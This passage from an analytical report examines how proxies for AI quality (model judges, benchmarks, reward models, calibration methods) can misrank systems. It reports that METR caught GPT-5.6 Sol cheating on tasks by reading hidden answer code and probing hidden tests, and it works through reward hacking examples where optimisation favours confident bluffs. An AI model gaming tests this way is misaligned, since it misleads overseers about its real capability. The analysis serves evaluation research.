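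Even at a correlation of 0.98, the typical system in a set of 38 is about two places away from its position in the Arena ranking. At 0.94, it is nearly four places away. Errors of that size matter mainly to someone choosing between systems of similar quality.

Developers are usually in that position, because they compare a new version of a system with the previous one. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) object that the usual tests of model judges don't resemble this use, and propose testing judges on pairs of systems closer in capability. Two versions of the same system might have similar offsets, which would help, unless the new version writes longer answers.

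A judge that orders chatbots correctly on general questions may have different offsets on medical advice if some systems write more cautiously there. Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking a judge against human annotations for the particular task before using it. Those annotations can reveal offsets only if they cover every system being compared.

### Human preference as the reference

Most of these studies use Chatbot Arena votes as the reference, and those votes also have errors. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard", because internet users may respond to surface features more than to qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. Gera and colleagues add that there is no single human preference, since some people like short answers and others like detail.

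Some of the disagreement between model judges and voters may be noise in the votes. Han and Kim describe an analysis by the Arena's own team, in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Either the models share a bias or many individual votes are unreliable.

Han and Kim's data suggest that unreliable votes are a large part of the explanation. Their three cheaper judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons in which each of them picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But when Han and Kim averaged all the comparisons between each pair of systems, the three judges were all wrong on only one of the 23 pairs. Averaging removes most of the noise in single votes, but it would often have left a shared bias in place.

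Voters may have offsets as well. All five judges scored the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. Either the judges share an offset against those systems, or the voters have one in their favour. The judges' agreement doesn't show which, because language models learn from much of the same text and may have the same faults. Similarly, several studies that used the same antibody repeated the same error about the vitamin D-binding protein.

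The two larger Anthropic judges agreed with voters less than the smaller one did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though they did not test this. If they are right, some of the reversals in their table are the voters' errors.

As with HbA1c and average glucose, the better reference depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants people to enjoy using its chatbot can reasonably rely on votes, but a hospital that wants accurate answers would do better with specialists, who can notice mistakes that a casual voter would miss. Specialists also disagree with each other, as the experts in *GDPval* did on 29% of comparisons, but averaging over more comparisons reduces that noise.

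Researchers could measure the voters' offset for length by writing two versions of each answer with the same facts, one concise and one padded, and showing both to voters, specialists and model judges. If the voters picked the padded version more often than the specialists did, the difference would be the voters' offset. If the model judges picked it even more often than the voters did, they would have a further offset.

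## Benchmarks and reward models as proxies for what systems can do

Many benchmarks use an answer key or an automatic test, so they can't favour long answers or a familiar style as a model judge can. But they can still have offsets. A model may have seen the test items during training. The tests may reject correct work or accept faulty work. The software that connects the model to the tasks may suit one model better than another. Some systems also get points by cheating.

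There is good evidence that all four problems distort scores, but less evidence that they have put systems in the wrong order.

### Faulty tests and items seen in training

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a problem that somebody reported in one of 12 open-source projects and that programmers later fixed. An AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and tries to fix the problem itself. Hidden tests then check whether its change solves the problem without breaking anything else.

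OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. Others tested for features that the description didn't ask for. In one case, the tests covered all three problems that the original fix had addressed, but the description covered only one.

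About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. If passing them requires luck or inside knowledge, an excellent programmer with neither would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced details that could only have come from their training. GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a short hint, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the details of another fix from little more than the task's ID number.

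GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software might have added it.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. The best score on the benchmark had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, so exposure to the tasks could create a gap between models as large as that rise. But all three models had seen some of the tasks, and OpenAI did not estimate how many points each had gained. The audit shows that scores were wrong and that the errors could be large enough to reverse the order of leading systems, but it does not identify any two systems that were in the wrong order.

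OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. That is reasonable for the last few points, but the audit gives no reason to doubt that a system scoring 80% is a better programmer than one scoring 30%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken, while a review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

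The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 70%, so the leading system must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and on others the system may have guessed or memorized an unstated requirement.

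OpenAI again reports no change in the order of systems. Rescoring every system on the sound tasks alone would be a simple check. The broken tasks are worth about 30 points, so two systems 5 points apart could easily change places.

### Private test sets

If exposure to public tasks inflates some systems' scores more than others', a switch to private tasks should change the gaps between them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, made such a switch in October 2026. Its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations, and 60% of the new version's weight is on private questions or held-out answers. The best open-weights model, which its developer plans to let anyone download, was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 points behind on the new one.

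That would make sense if open-weights models had benefited more from public test items. But Artificial Analysis also replaced several benchmarks and changed how much each one counted, and harder tasks alone could have widened the gap. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to give the same systems public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

The choice of tasks affects how models rank, even when every test is sound. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra has 57. Claude is 4 points ahead on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, and Astra is 4 points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks. Each counts for 15% of the index. If the index dropped FrontierCode and doubled the weight on Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra would gain 1.2 points on Claude, about enough to erase Claude's lead. Someone choosing a model for programming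 or research should therefore look at the part of the index that covers that work.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

A correct test can still be a poor proxy for useful work. Programmers on open-source projects submit their changes as pull requests, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied whether maintainers would accept AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

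The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this as a limit on what the systems can do, because a human programmer would normally get feedback and a chance to revise.

According to LeadDev, maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing work, depending on the model. If the rejection rate were the same for every model, the benchmark would overstate their usefulness but still rank them correctly. The next table uses invented pass rates to show how much unequal rejection rates could affect the ranking.

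| System | Passes the tests | Maintainers reject | Acceptable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | one half | 30% |
| B | 70% | two-thirds | 23% |

System B scores higher on the benchmark, but System A produces more work that a maintainer would accept. This is the same problem of unequal slopes as with hardbacks printed on heavier paper.

The range in rejection rates may be partly due to chance. If maintainers had reviewed 60 passing changes from each model, the margin of error on the difference between two rejection rates would be about 17 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between one half and two-thirds. The study is strong evidence that the benchmark overstates how much of the work is usable, but only weak evidence that it puts some models in the wrong order.

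### The software around the model

A *harness* is the program that connects a model to a test. It sends the model each task, carries out the model's actions, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses.

The clearest examples come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Players score higher if they use fewer actions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has a standard harness for all models.

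GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, officially scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

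ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's model an official score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI claims that its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was actually ahead with 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. If OpenAI is right, the standard harness had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

But OpenAI used the public games, while the official scores come from a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially. If the same ratio applied to the improved score, 38.3% would become roughly 22%, and Claude Opus 5 would still be ahead, though the ratio may differ with another harness. Changing the harness clearly narrowed the gap, but it is uncertain whether it reversed the order.

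Claude Opus 5 might also do better with another harness. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims a nearly perfect score for it. This is a developer's claim about its own software, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that the standard harness held back Claude Opus 5 as well as OpenAI's model.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, with the standard harness and with the Provider Adapter, a harness that keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

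| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If each setting counts as a separate system, the two harnesses put three of the 15 pairs in opposite orders. These reversals are weak evidence, because all the scores in the last column are within about 3 points of each other and may differ by chance. The difference in overall scores between the harnesses is much clearer. The model scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

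Many people, including the technology site TNW in its launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later explained that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. Astra is ahead either way, but comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates its lead.

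ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. François Chollet, one of ARC Prize's founders, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer. He admits that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

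A shared harness can still shift different models' scores by different amounts. Similarly, the monoclonal antibody test was identical for everyone but gave low readings for people with one variant of the protein. A buyer should look at scores from a harness like the software they will use, because they will be using the whole system and not just the model.

### Cheating

A system can also get a high score by exploiting a mistake in the test. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model found hidden code that described the expected answer, and in another it submitted work designed to reveal the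 hidden tests.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The longest ones are far longer than any task in the test, which take people about a day at most.

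Whether cheating counts as success affects the order of systems as well as their scores. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. A fair comparison would have to apply the same rule to all three models. Counting cheating as success would also raise the other two models' scores, but the model that cheats most could gain the most.

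Each rule for scoring tasks on which a system cheated depends on an assumption about what the system would have done without the loophole, and the choice of rule can change which system ranks higher. Suppose that A and B each attempt 100 tasks. A completes 50 without cheating and fails the rest. B completes 40 without cheating, cheats on 30 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, A leads by 50% to 40%. If it counts as success, B leads by 70% to 50%. If the 30 tasks are left out of B's score, B completes 40 out of 70, or 57%, and still leads.

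Rerunning the 30 tasks with the loopholes closed would show whether B is ahead, which it is if it completes more than 10 of them. Leaving those tasks out works only if B would have done as well on them as on its other tasks, which is unlikely if systems cheat mostly on tasks they find difficult. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving tasks out also meant that METR had no data for several of the long tasks it needed most.

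METR thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so the offset could change from one test to the next. METR judged the model partly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems.

### Predicting a full score from a few items

Running a large benchmark can be expensive. Each of ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. To save money, evaluators can run a new system on a few items and predict its full score. They take earlier systems' results on every item, choose a small set of items that together track the full score, and fit a formula that converts a score on that set into a full score. The small set is then a proxy for the benchmark, which is itself a proxy for what the system can do.

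The formula can fit the earlier systems perfectly and still misrank new ones. Suppose a benchmark has 800 ordinary questions and 200 hard ones, and no earlier system could answer any of the hard ones. The small set leaves out the hard questions because they don't help distinguish the earlier systems. Each earlier system's full score is exactly 0.8 times its score on the ordinary questions, so the formula uses that rule. It can then misrank two stronger systems that answer different numbers of the hard questions.

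| System | Ordinary questions | Hard questions | Full score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% | 76% | 76% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 82% | 72% |

The prediction puts A first, although B's true score is 6 points higher. Adding more of the ordinary questions to the small set would not help. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, raise this concern about systems stronger than the ones used to fit the formula. These stronger systems are often the ones evaluators most want to measure.

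A random sample from all 1,000 questions avoids this problem. With 100 questions, the estimate for each system would typically be off by about 4 points, so the sample could easily put A and B in the wrong order too. But these errors are random, and a larger sample would reduce them.

Evaluators also leave out easy items. For its new index, Artificial Analysis took a benchmark of 70 physics questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had answered correctly in all five attempts. Removing these questions can't change which of two systems is ahead if both can answer all 30. A weaker system might miss some of them, so removing them could change its position relative to similar systems.

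### Selecting on the proxy

Developers may also produce many versions of a system and keep the one with the highest score, or train a model to produce answers that score well. Either process favours anything that raises the score, including behaviour that the proxy rates too highly.

Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model. Their true quality has an SD of 1 point, the benchmark's error has an SD of 3 points, and both are normally distributed. On average, the version with the best score will be 7.9 points above the mean on the benchmark but only 0.8 points above it in true quality. Random errors exaggerate the expected gain about tenfold, but they don't reverse it.

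Training can do more damage because it can change a system in ways that increase the proxy's errors. Developers often train a chatbot on the scores that a reward model gives its answers. This makes high-scoring answers more common, including bad answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### Proxies that never reverse two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a proxy that is safe from this problem. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as how often a chatbot gives each kind of answer. Write *J* for a policy's average score, with a subscript for the proxy (*S*) or the reference (*Y*). A proxy is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two, π and π′, for which

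$$J_S(\pi') > J_S(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_Y(\pi') < J_Y(\pi)$$

A proxy is *unhackable* if it never puts two policies in the opposite order from the reference measure. It may still give equal scores to two policies that differ on the reference.

Giving every answer the right rank is not enough. Suppose that a chatbot can give three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Reference value | Proxy value |
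|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 2 | 1 |
| Complete | 3 | 3 |

A chatbot that always gives partial answers averages 2 on the reference and 1 on the proxy. A chatbot that gives wrong answers half the time and complete answers the other half averages 1.5 on both, so it ranks higher on the proxy even though the first chatbot is better by the reference.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable when policies can vary freely. Their theorem requires the set of policies to contain an open region, which means some policy together with every policy close enough to it. Then an unhackable proxy must either put all the policies in exactly the same order as the reference, or be trivial, giving them all the same score. (The other trivial case is a reference that doesn't distinguish the policies at all.)

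A policy's average score is the sum of the values of its possible behaviors, each weighted by how often the policy does it. The proxy and the reference each rise fastest when those frequencies change in a particular direction. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change raises the proxy and lowers the reference. For the three answers, the directions match only if the gaps between the proxy's values have the same proportions as the gaps between the reference's, as with values of 0, 4 and 6.

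The theorem does not apply to a buyer choosing between a few finished systems. If the only options were a chatbot that always answered wrongly, one that always answered partially and one that always answered completely, the proxy in the table would be unhackable. But a developer training a model makes small changes to how often it gives each kind of answer, which is much closer to the theorem's condition.

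The definition is also very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the loss is tiny or training would never produce either policy. Nearly every useful proxy therefore counts as hackable. A developer needs to know how much harm selecting on the proxy is likely to do.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to that question. The proxy must correlate with the reference over the behaviour of some starting policy, and optimising the proxy must produce a policy that does worse on the reference than the starting policy did. This resembles the surrogate paradox in medicine, with training in place of the drug.

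Suppose a chatbot gives each question a poor answer 49.5% of the time, a good answer 49.5% of the time, and a bluff 1% of the time. A bluff is a confident invention that does more harm than a poor answer.

| Answer | Frequency | Reference value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Bluff | 1% | −1 | 2 |

The reward model's scores correlate at 0.83 with the reference measure on the chatbot's ordinary answers. The simplest way to use the reward model is to have the chatbot write several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, and the results depend on how many answers it writes.

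| Answers per question | Average reward-model score | Average reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 1.92 | −0.85 |

Choosing among four answers is a clear improvement, because it removes most of the poor ones and the four rarely include a bluff. A set of 64 answers includes a bluff nearly half the time, and a set of 256 almost always does. The reward model's score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who watched only that score would think the chatbot was still improving.

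The correlation would be higher if bluffs were rarer, reaching 0.98 if they made up 0.1% of the answers. A chatbot trained to bluff every time would be just as bad as before, but a sample of the starting chatbot's answers would give even less warning of this.

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a limit on how much harm is possible. Let π₀ be the starting policy, π the new one, *r* the correlation under the starting policy, and σ the standard deviation of each measure under it. Then

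$$\frac{J_Y(\pi)-J_Y(\pi_0)}{\sigma_Y} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_S(\pi)-J_S(\pi_0)}{\sigma_S} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The last term depends on how far the behaviour has moved. With *q* for the frequency of each kind of answer under the starting policy and *p* for its frequency under the new one,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{q_i}$$

The limit comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the reference and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A gain in the remainder raises the proxy without raising the reference. The remainder's standard deviation is √(1 − *r*²) times the proxy's, and a change in the frequencies can raise its average by at most that standard deviation times √χ². Any further gain in the proxy must come from the part that follows the reference.

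Suppose training changes the chatbot's answers to 20% poor, 79% good and 1% bluffs. Then χ² is 0.35, and the formula guarantees that the reference value has risen by at least 0.15. The actual rise is 0.30. If the chatbot instead learns to bluff every time, χ² is 99 and the formula guarantees nothing. Because χ² divides by the starting frequency, it increases sharply when a rare kind of answer becomes common.

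The limit is therefore a reason to keep a trained model close to the starting one, at least until someone has checked the new behaviour against the reference. However, it is harder to apply to a real chatbot than to the example, which has only three kinds of answer. A real chatbot can write an enormous number of different answers, and nobody knows how often each occurs.

### Whether an accurate reward model trains a better system

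Developers often choose between reward models by comparing their accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Accuracy is then a proxy for the quality of the system trained with the reward model, and it can rank reward models in the wrong order.

The reward model in the example is 96% accurate on pairs of different kinds of answer from the starting chatbot. It is always right when it compares a poor answer with a good one and always wrong when one of the answers is a bluff, but few pairs include a bluff. Suppose a second reward model gives a score of 1 to four-fifths of the good answers and 0 to all other answers. If a tie counts as half right, this second model is 89% accurate on the same pairs.

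| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the starting chatbot's answers | 96% | 89% |
| Reference value, best of 4 answers | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Reference value, best of 256 answers | −0.85 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of each kind of answer | 33% | 77% |

With four answers per question, the two reward models do about equally well. With 256, the less accurate one does far better, because its errors never make a bad answer look good. The last row shows that a different test would have put them in the right order. A test set drawn from ordinary answers contains few of the kind that get selected from a large pool, so it helps to add examples of ways a system might exploit the reward model.

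These numbers show what can happen but not how often. To find out, researchers would have to train a system with each of several reward models and have people rate the results. Each reward model would provide only one data point, so the sample would be small, as it is when evaluators compare nine chatbots. If ten reward models gave a correlation of 0.5 between the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the trained system, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9.

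A developer who has already trained a system can check it more directly by having people rate a sample of its new answers. Even 100 ratings would be enough to reveal the bluffs in the chatbot that chooses from 64 answers, because nearly half of its answers would be bluffs.

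## Correcting a proxy with a small reference sample

A bookseller who estimates word counts from thickness could correct for the boards in hardbacks by counting the words in a few hardbacks and a few paperbacks, chosen at random, and comparing each count with the estimate. The estimates would be about 3 thousand words too high for the hardbacks and about right for the paperbacks. Subtracting each group's average error from its average estimate lowers the hardback average from 53 to 50 thousand words and leaves the paperback average at 52 thousand, so the paperbacks are correctly ranked as longer.

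Evaluators usually correct offsets by applying the reference measure to a small random sample from every group, estimating the proxy's average error in each group, and subtracting that error from the group's average proxy score. Each reference measurement is called a *label*.

### How many labels the correction needs

The average error in a small sample differs by chance from the group's true offset, so the correction adds some noise. But the errors in the thickness estimates have an SD of only 4 thousand words, compared with 10 thousand for the word counts. Estimating the average error therefore takes fewer books than estimating the average length with the same precision.

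Suppose that the bookseller has unlimited thickness measurements and counts the words in *m* books of each binding. The standard error of the corrected gap is √(16/*m* + 16/*m*). The true gap is 2 thousand words, so the expected *z* reaches 1.96 when

$$m = 32 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{2}\right)^2 \approx 31$$

Without the thickness measurements, 100 replaces 16 and the answer is about 193. Either study would have only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because the estimated gap is as likely to fall below 2 thousand words as above it. Researchers usually plan for a chance of at least 80%, which takes about twice as many labels.

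| Chance of a significant result | Labels per binding, with thickness | Labels per binding, word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 193 |
| 80% | 63 | 393 |

The correction helps even with very few counts. With 22 counts of each binding and no thickness measurements, the paperbacks come first about 75% of the time. Adding the thickness measurements raises that to about 95%. If only 1,000 books of each binding are measured, instead of an unlimited number, 37 counts per binding achieve the same result as the 31.

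### What the correlation is good for

The within-group correlation *r* between thickness and word count determines how many labels the proxy saves, even though it did not determine the order of the groups. With unlimited proxy scores and the best weight on them, the share of labels still needed is 1 − *r*².

| Within-group correlation | Labels still needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
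| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

For the novels, *r* is 0.93 and the share is 14%, so 27 counts per binding would be enough instead of 31. The small improvement comes from first multiplying the thickness estimates by 0.86, because part of their variation is noise. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the labels.

*Prediction-powered inference* is a general version of the correction. It works with any automatic prediction *f* of the reference value, such as a model judge's score. With *N* predictions and *m* labels from the same group, the estimate of the group's average is

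$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second is the average error on the labelled cases. Poor predictions make the second term noisy, but the estimate is still right on average if the evaluator chose the labelled cases at random. For example, someone who counted words only in the hardbacks that looked unusually thick would overestimate the offset and subtract too much.

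Unell and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate from very few labels can be too noisy to use. To estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's, they choose which answers people should score. They draw several random subsets of answers and keep the one where the judge's correlation with other models is closest to its value over all the answers. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a single random subset. They estimated correlations, so the result doesn't show that choosing answers this way would improve estimates of systems' averages.

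### Borrowing a calibration from another group

Collecting labels from every group can be slow or impossible. A trial that has just ended has no ten-year outcomes yet, and a company that tests a new chatbot version every day may not want to pay people to read each version's answers. The alternative is to use labels from one group to fit a *calibration*, a rule that turns proxy scores into estimates of the reference measure, and then apply it to other groups.

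In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the *surrogate index*, which works this way. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe it as a learned mapping from cheap proxies to an expensive outcome:

$$f(S, X) \approx E[Y \mid S, X]$$

*S* can be several quick measurements, *X* is background information about each case, and *E* means the average. A researcher fits *f* to a data set that includes the slow outcome, then applies it in a trial, which usually has only the quick measurements. In that case, the researcher has to assume that the treatment affects the slow outcome only through the quick measurements, and that the quick measurements and the slow outcome are related in the same way in both data sets.

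For comparing averages, a weaker condition is enough. The calibration has to *transport*, meaning that its errors average zero in the new group:

$$E_{\text{new group}}[\,Y - f(S,X)\,] = 0$$

A calibration fitted on paperbacks does not carry over to hardbacks. The regression line for paperbacks predicts 52 thousand words plus 0.86 times the amount by which the thickness estimate exceeds 52 thousand. The hardbacks' estimates average 53 thousand, so their calibrated average is 52.9 thousand, and they still rank above the paperbacks.

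The boards cause most of that error, but a calibration borrowed from another group can be wrong even without them. Suppose the boards add no thickness, and hardbacks average 40 thousand words and paperbacks 60 thousand. The line fitted to the paperbacks would then put the hardbacks' average at 42.8 thousand. Regression moves predictions towards the labelled group's average, and moves them further when the proxy is noisier. If the proxy carried no information, the calibration would give every group the labelled group's average.

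### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan apply the surrogate index to model judges and add a test of whether the calibration transports. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and had five systems answer all of them:

- a base system, Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary instructions
- a clone of it, with the same model and instructions but a different random seed
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
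- the base model with instructions to imagine parallel universes and pick the reply that most improves the user's life
- the base model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, which scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people. GPT-5 is a stronger OpenAI model and cost about 16 times as much per answer. Both models received the same scoring instructions. Landesberg and Narayan rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

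The calibration first fits a smooth curve that predicts GPT-5's score from the judge's score and the length of the answer. It then ranks the answers by that prediction and finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases, a method called isotonic regression. This keeps the average calibrated score equal to the average label. The calibration uses labels for a sample of the base system's answers, then converts the judge's scores for all five systems.

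The five systems form ten pairs, and the next table gives the share of these pairs ranked in the same order as by GPT-5's full scores. Each figure is an average over 25 combinations of sample size and share of answers labelled, with 50 repetitions of each combination.

| Scores used | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% |
| Calibrated on the judge's score alone | 91.8% |
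| Calibrated on score and length | 94.4% |

The best result, 99%, came from using all the prompts and labelling 5% of the base system's answers. At the published prices, that costs $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score every answer from all five systems.

The raw scores therefore put about one pair in ten in the wrong order on average. The pair most likely to be misordered is the base system and its clone, which differ only in their random seeds and should be almost exactly equal. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, re-analysed a small public sample of the same data and found that the judge and GPT-5 put this pair in opposite orders, and did the same with the base system and the parallel-universe version. But these comparisons used only 14 and 15 prompts, and the gaps between the judge's scores were 0.018 and 0.007, so chance could easily explain both results. Landesberg and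 Narayan warn that uncalibrated judges "can invert rankings entirely", but this did not happen in their own benchmark.

Most of the improvement in the table came from adding length. Calibrating on the judge's score alone gained only 0.9 points, because applying the same rising curve to every system rarely changes the order of their averages. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 calibration methods on five sets of human ratings and found the same for single answers. Most of the methods brought the judges' scores significantly closer to people's, but the median Spearman correlation with people's scores was 0.494 before and after calibration. Correcting for length can change the order because systems write different amounts, so the correction removes a different amount from each system's score.

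### Confidence intervals that never contain the answer

Landesberg and Narayan also checked how often a 95% confidence interval around a system's average judge score contained its average GPT-5 score. It did not in any of the 50 repetitions. In Sood's sample, the judge's scores for the base system's answers average 0.84 and GPT-5's average 0.75. With a thousand answers, the interval extends less than 0.01 on either side of the judge's average, which is too narrow to include GPT-5's.

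The 0% coverage of the raw scores matters less to someone who only wants a ranking. An error of 0.09 that all systems share cancels when they are compared, so the raw scores could still put nine in ten pairs in the right order. But the intervals would badly mislead someone who needed to know whether a system scored above 0.8.

Confidence intervals that treat the fitted calibration curve as exact are too narrow and contain the reference average only 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan refit the curve on thousands of random resamples of the data and add the average error among the labelled answers, as in prediction-powered inference. The intervals then contain the reference average about 95% of the time. These figures exclude the deliberately unhelpful system.

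### The unhelpful system

Landesberg and Narayan test whether the calibration carries over to each system by scoring some of that system's answers with the reference measure and checking whether the average error is zero. The clone, the larger model and the parallel-universe version passed. The unhelpful system failed with an average error of −0.31, so the calibrated judge's scores for it were too high by almost a third of the scale on average.

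The system still came last, at about 0.48 compared with about 0.75 for the others. Landesberg and Narayan call 0.48 the corrected value, but it makes more sense as the estimate before correction. If it were the corrected value, the earlier estimate would have been 0.79, higher than the others, yet they say the error did not change the system's rank.

If so, the calibration probably made this estimate worse. On 20 prompts in Sood's sample, the unhelpful system was 0.54 below the base system on the raw judge scores and 0.65 below it on GPT-5's scores. Calibration reduced the judge's gap to about 0.27. The judge may often have been wrong when it gave the base system's answers low scores, so the fitted curve would convert low scores into middling ones. But the unhelpful system was meant to mislead people, so its low scores were mostly deserved.

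When the test fails for a system, Landesberg and Narayan either recalibrate with labels from that system or report no absolute score for it. They could also subtract the average error, which would make the method the same as the correction in the bookshop.

### When a calibration passes for the wrong reason

A second experiment used programming problems, where the reference was whether the code passed its tests. The judge, GPT-4o mini, estimated each program's chance of passing. The calibration came from a base system built on GPT-4o. Adding back the reported errors gives the calibrated estimates for the two systems that failed the transport test.

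| System | Programs that passed | Average error | Calibrated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 87.4% | | |
| Expert instructions | 87.2% | passed the test | |
| Minimal instructions | 87.4% | passed the test | |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −6.5 points | 87.4% |
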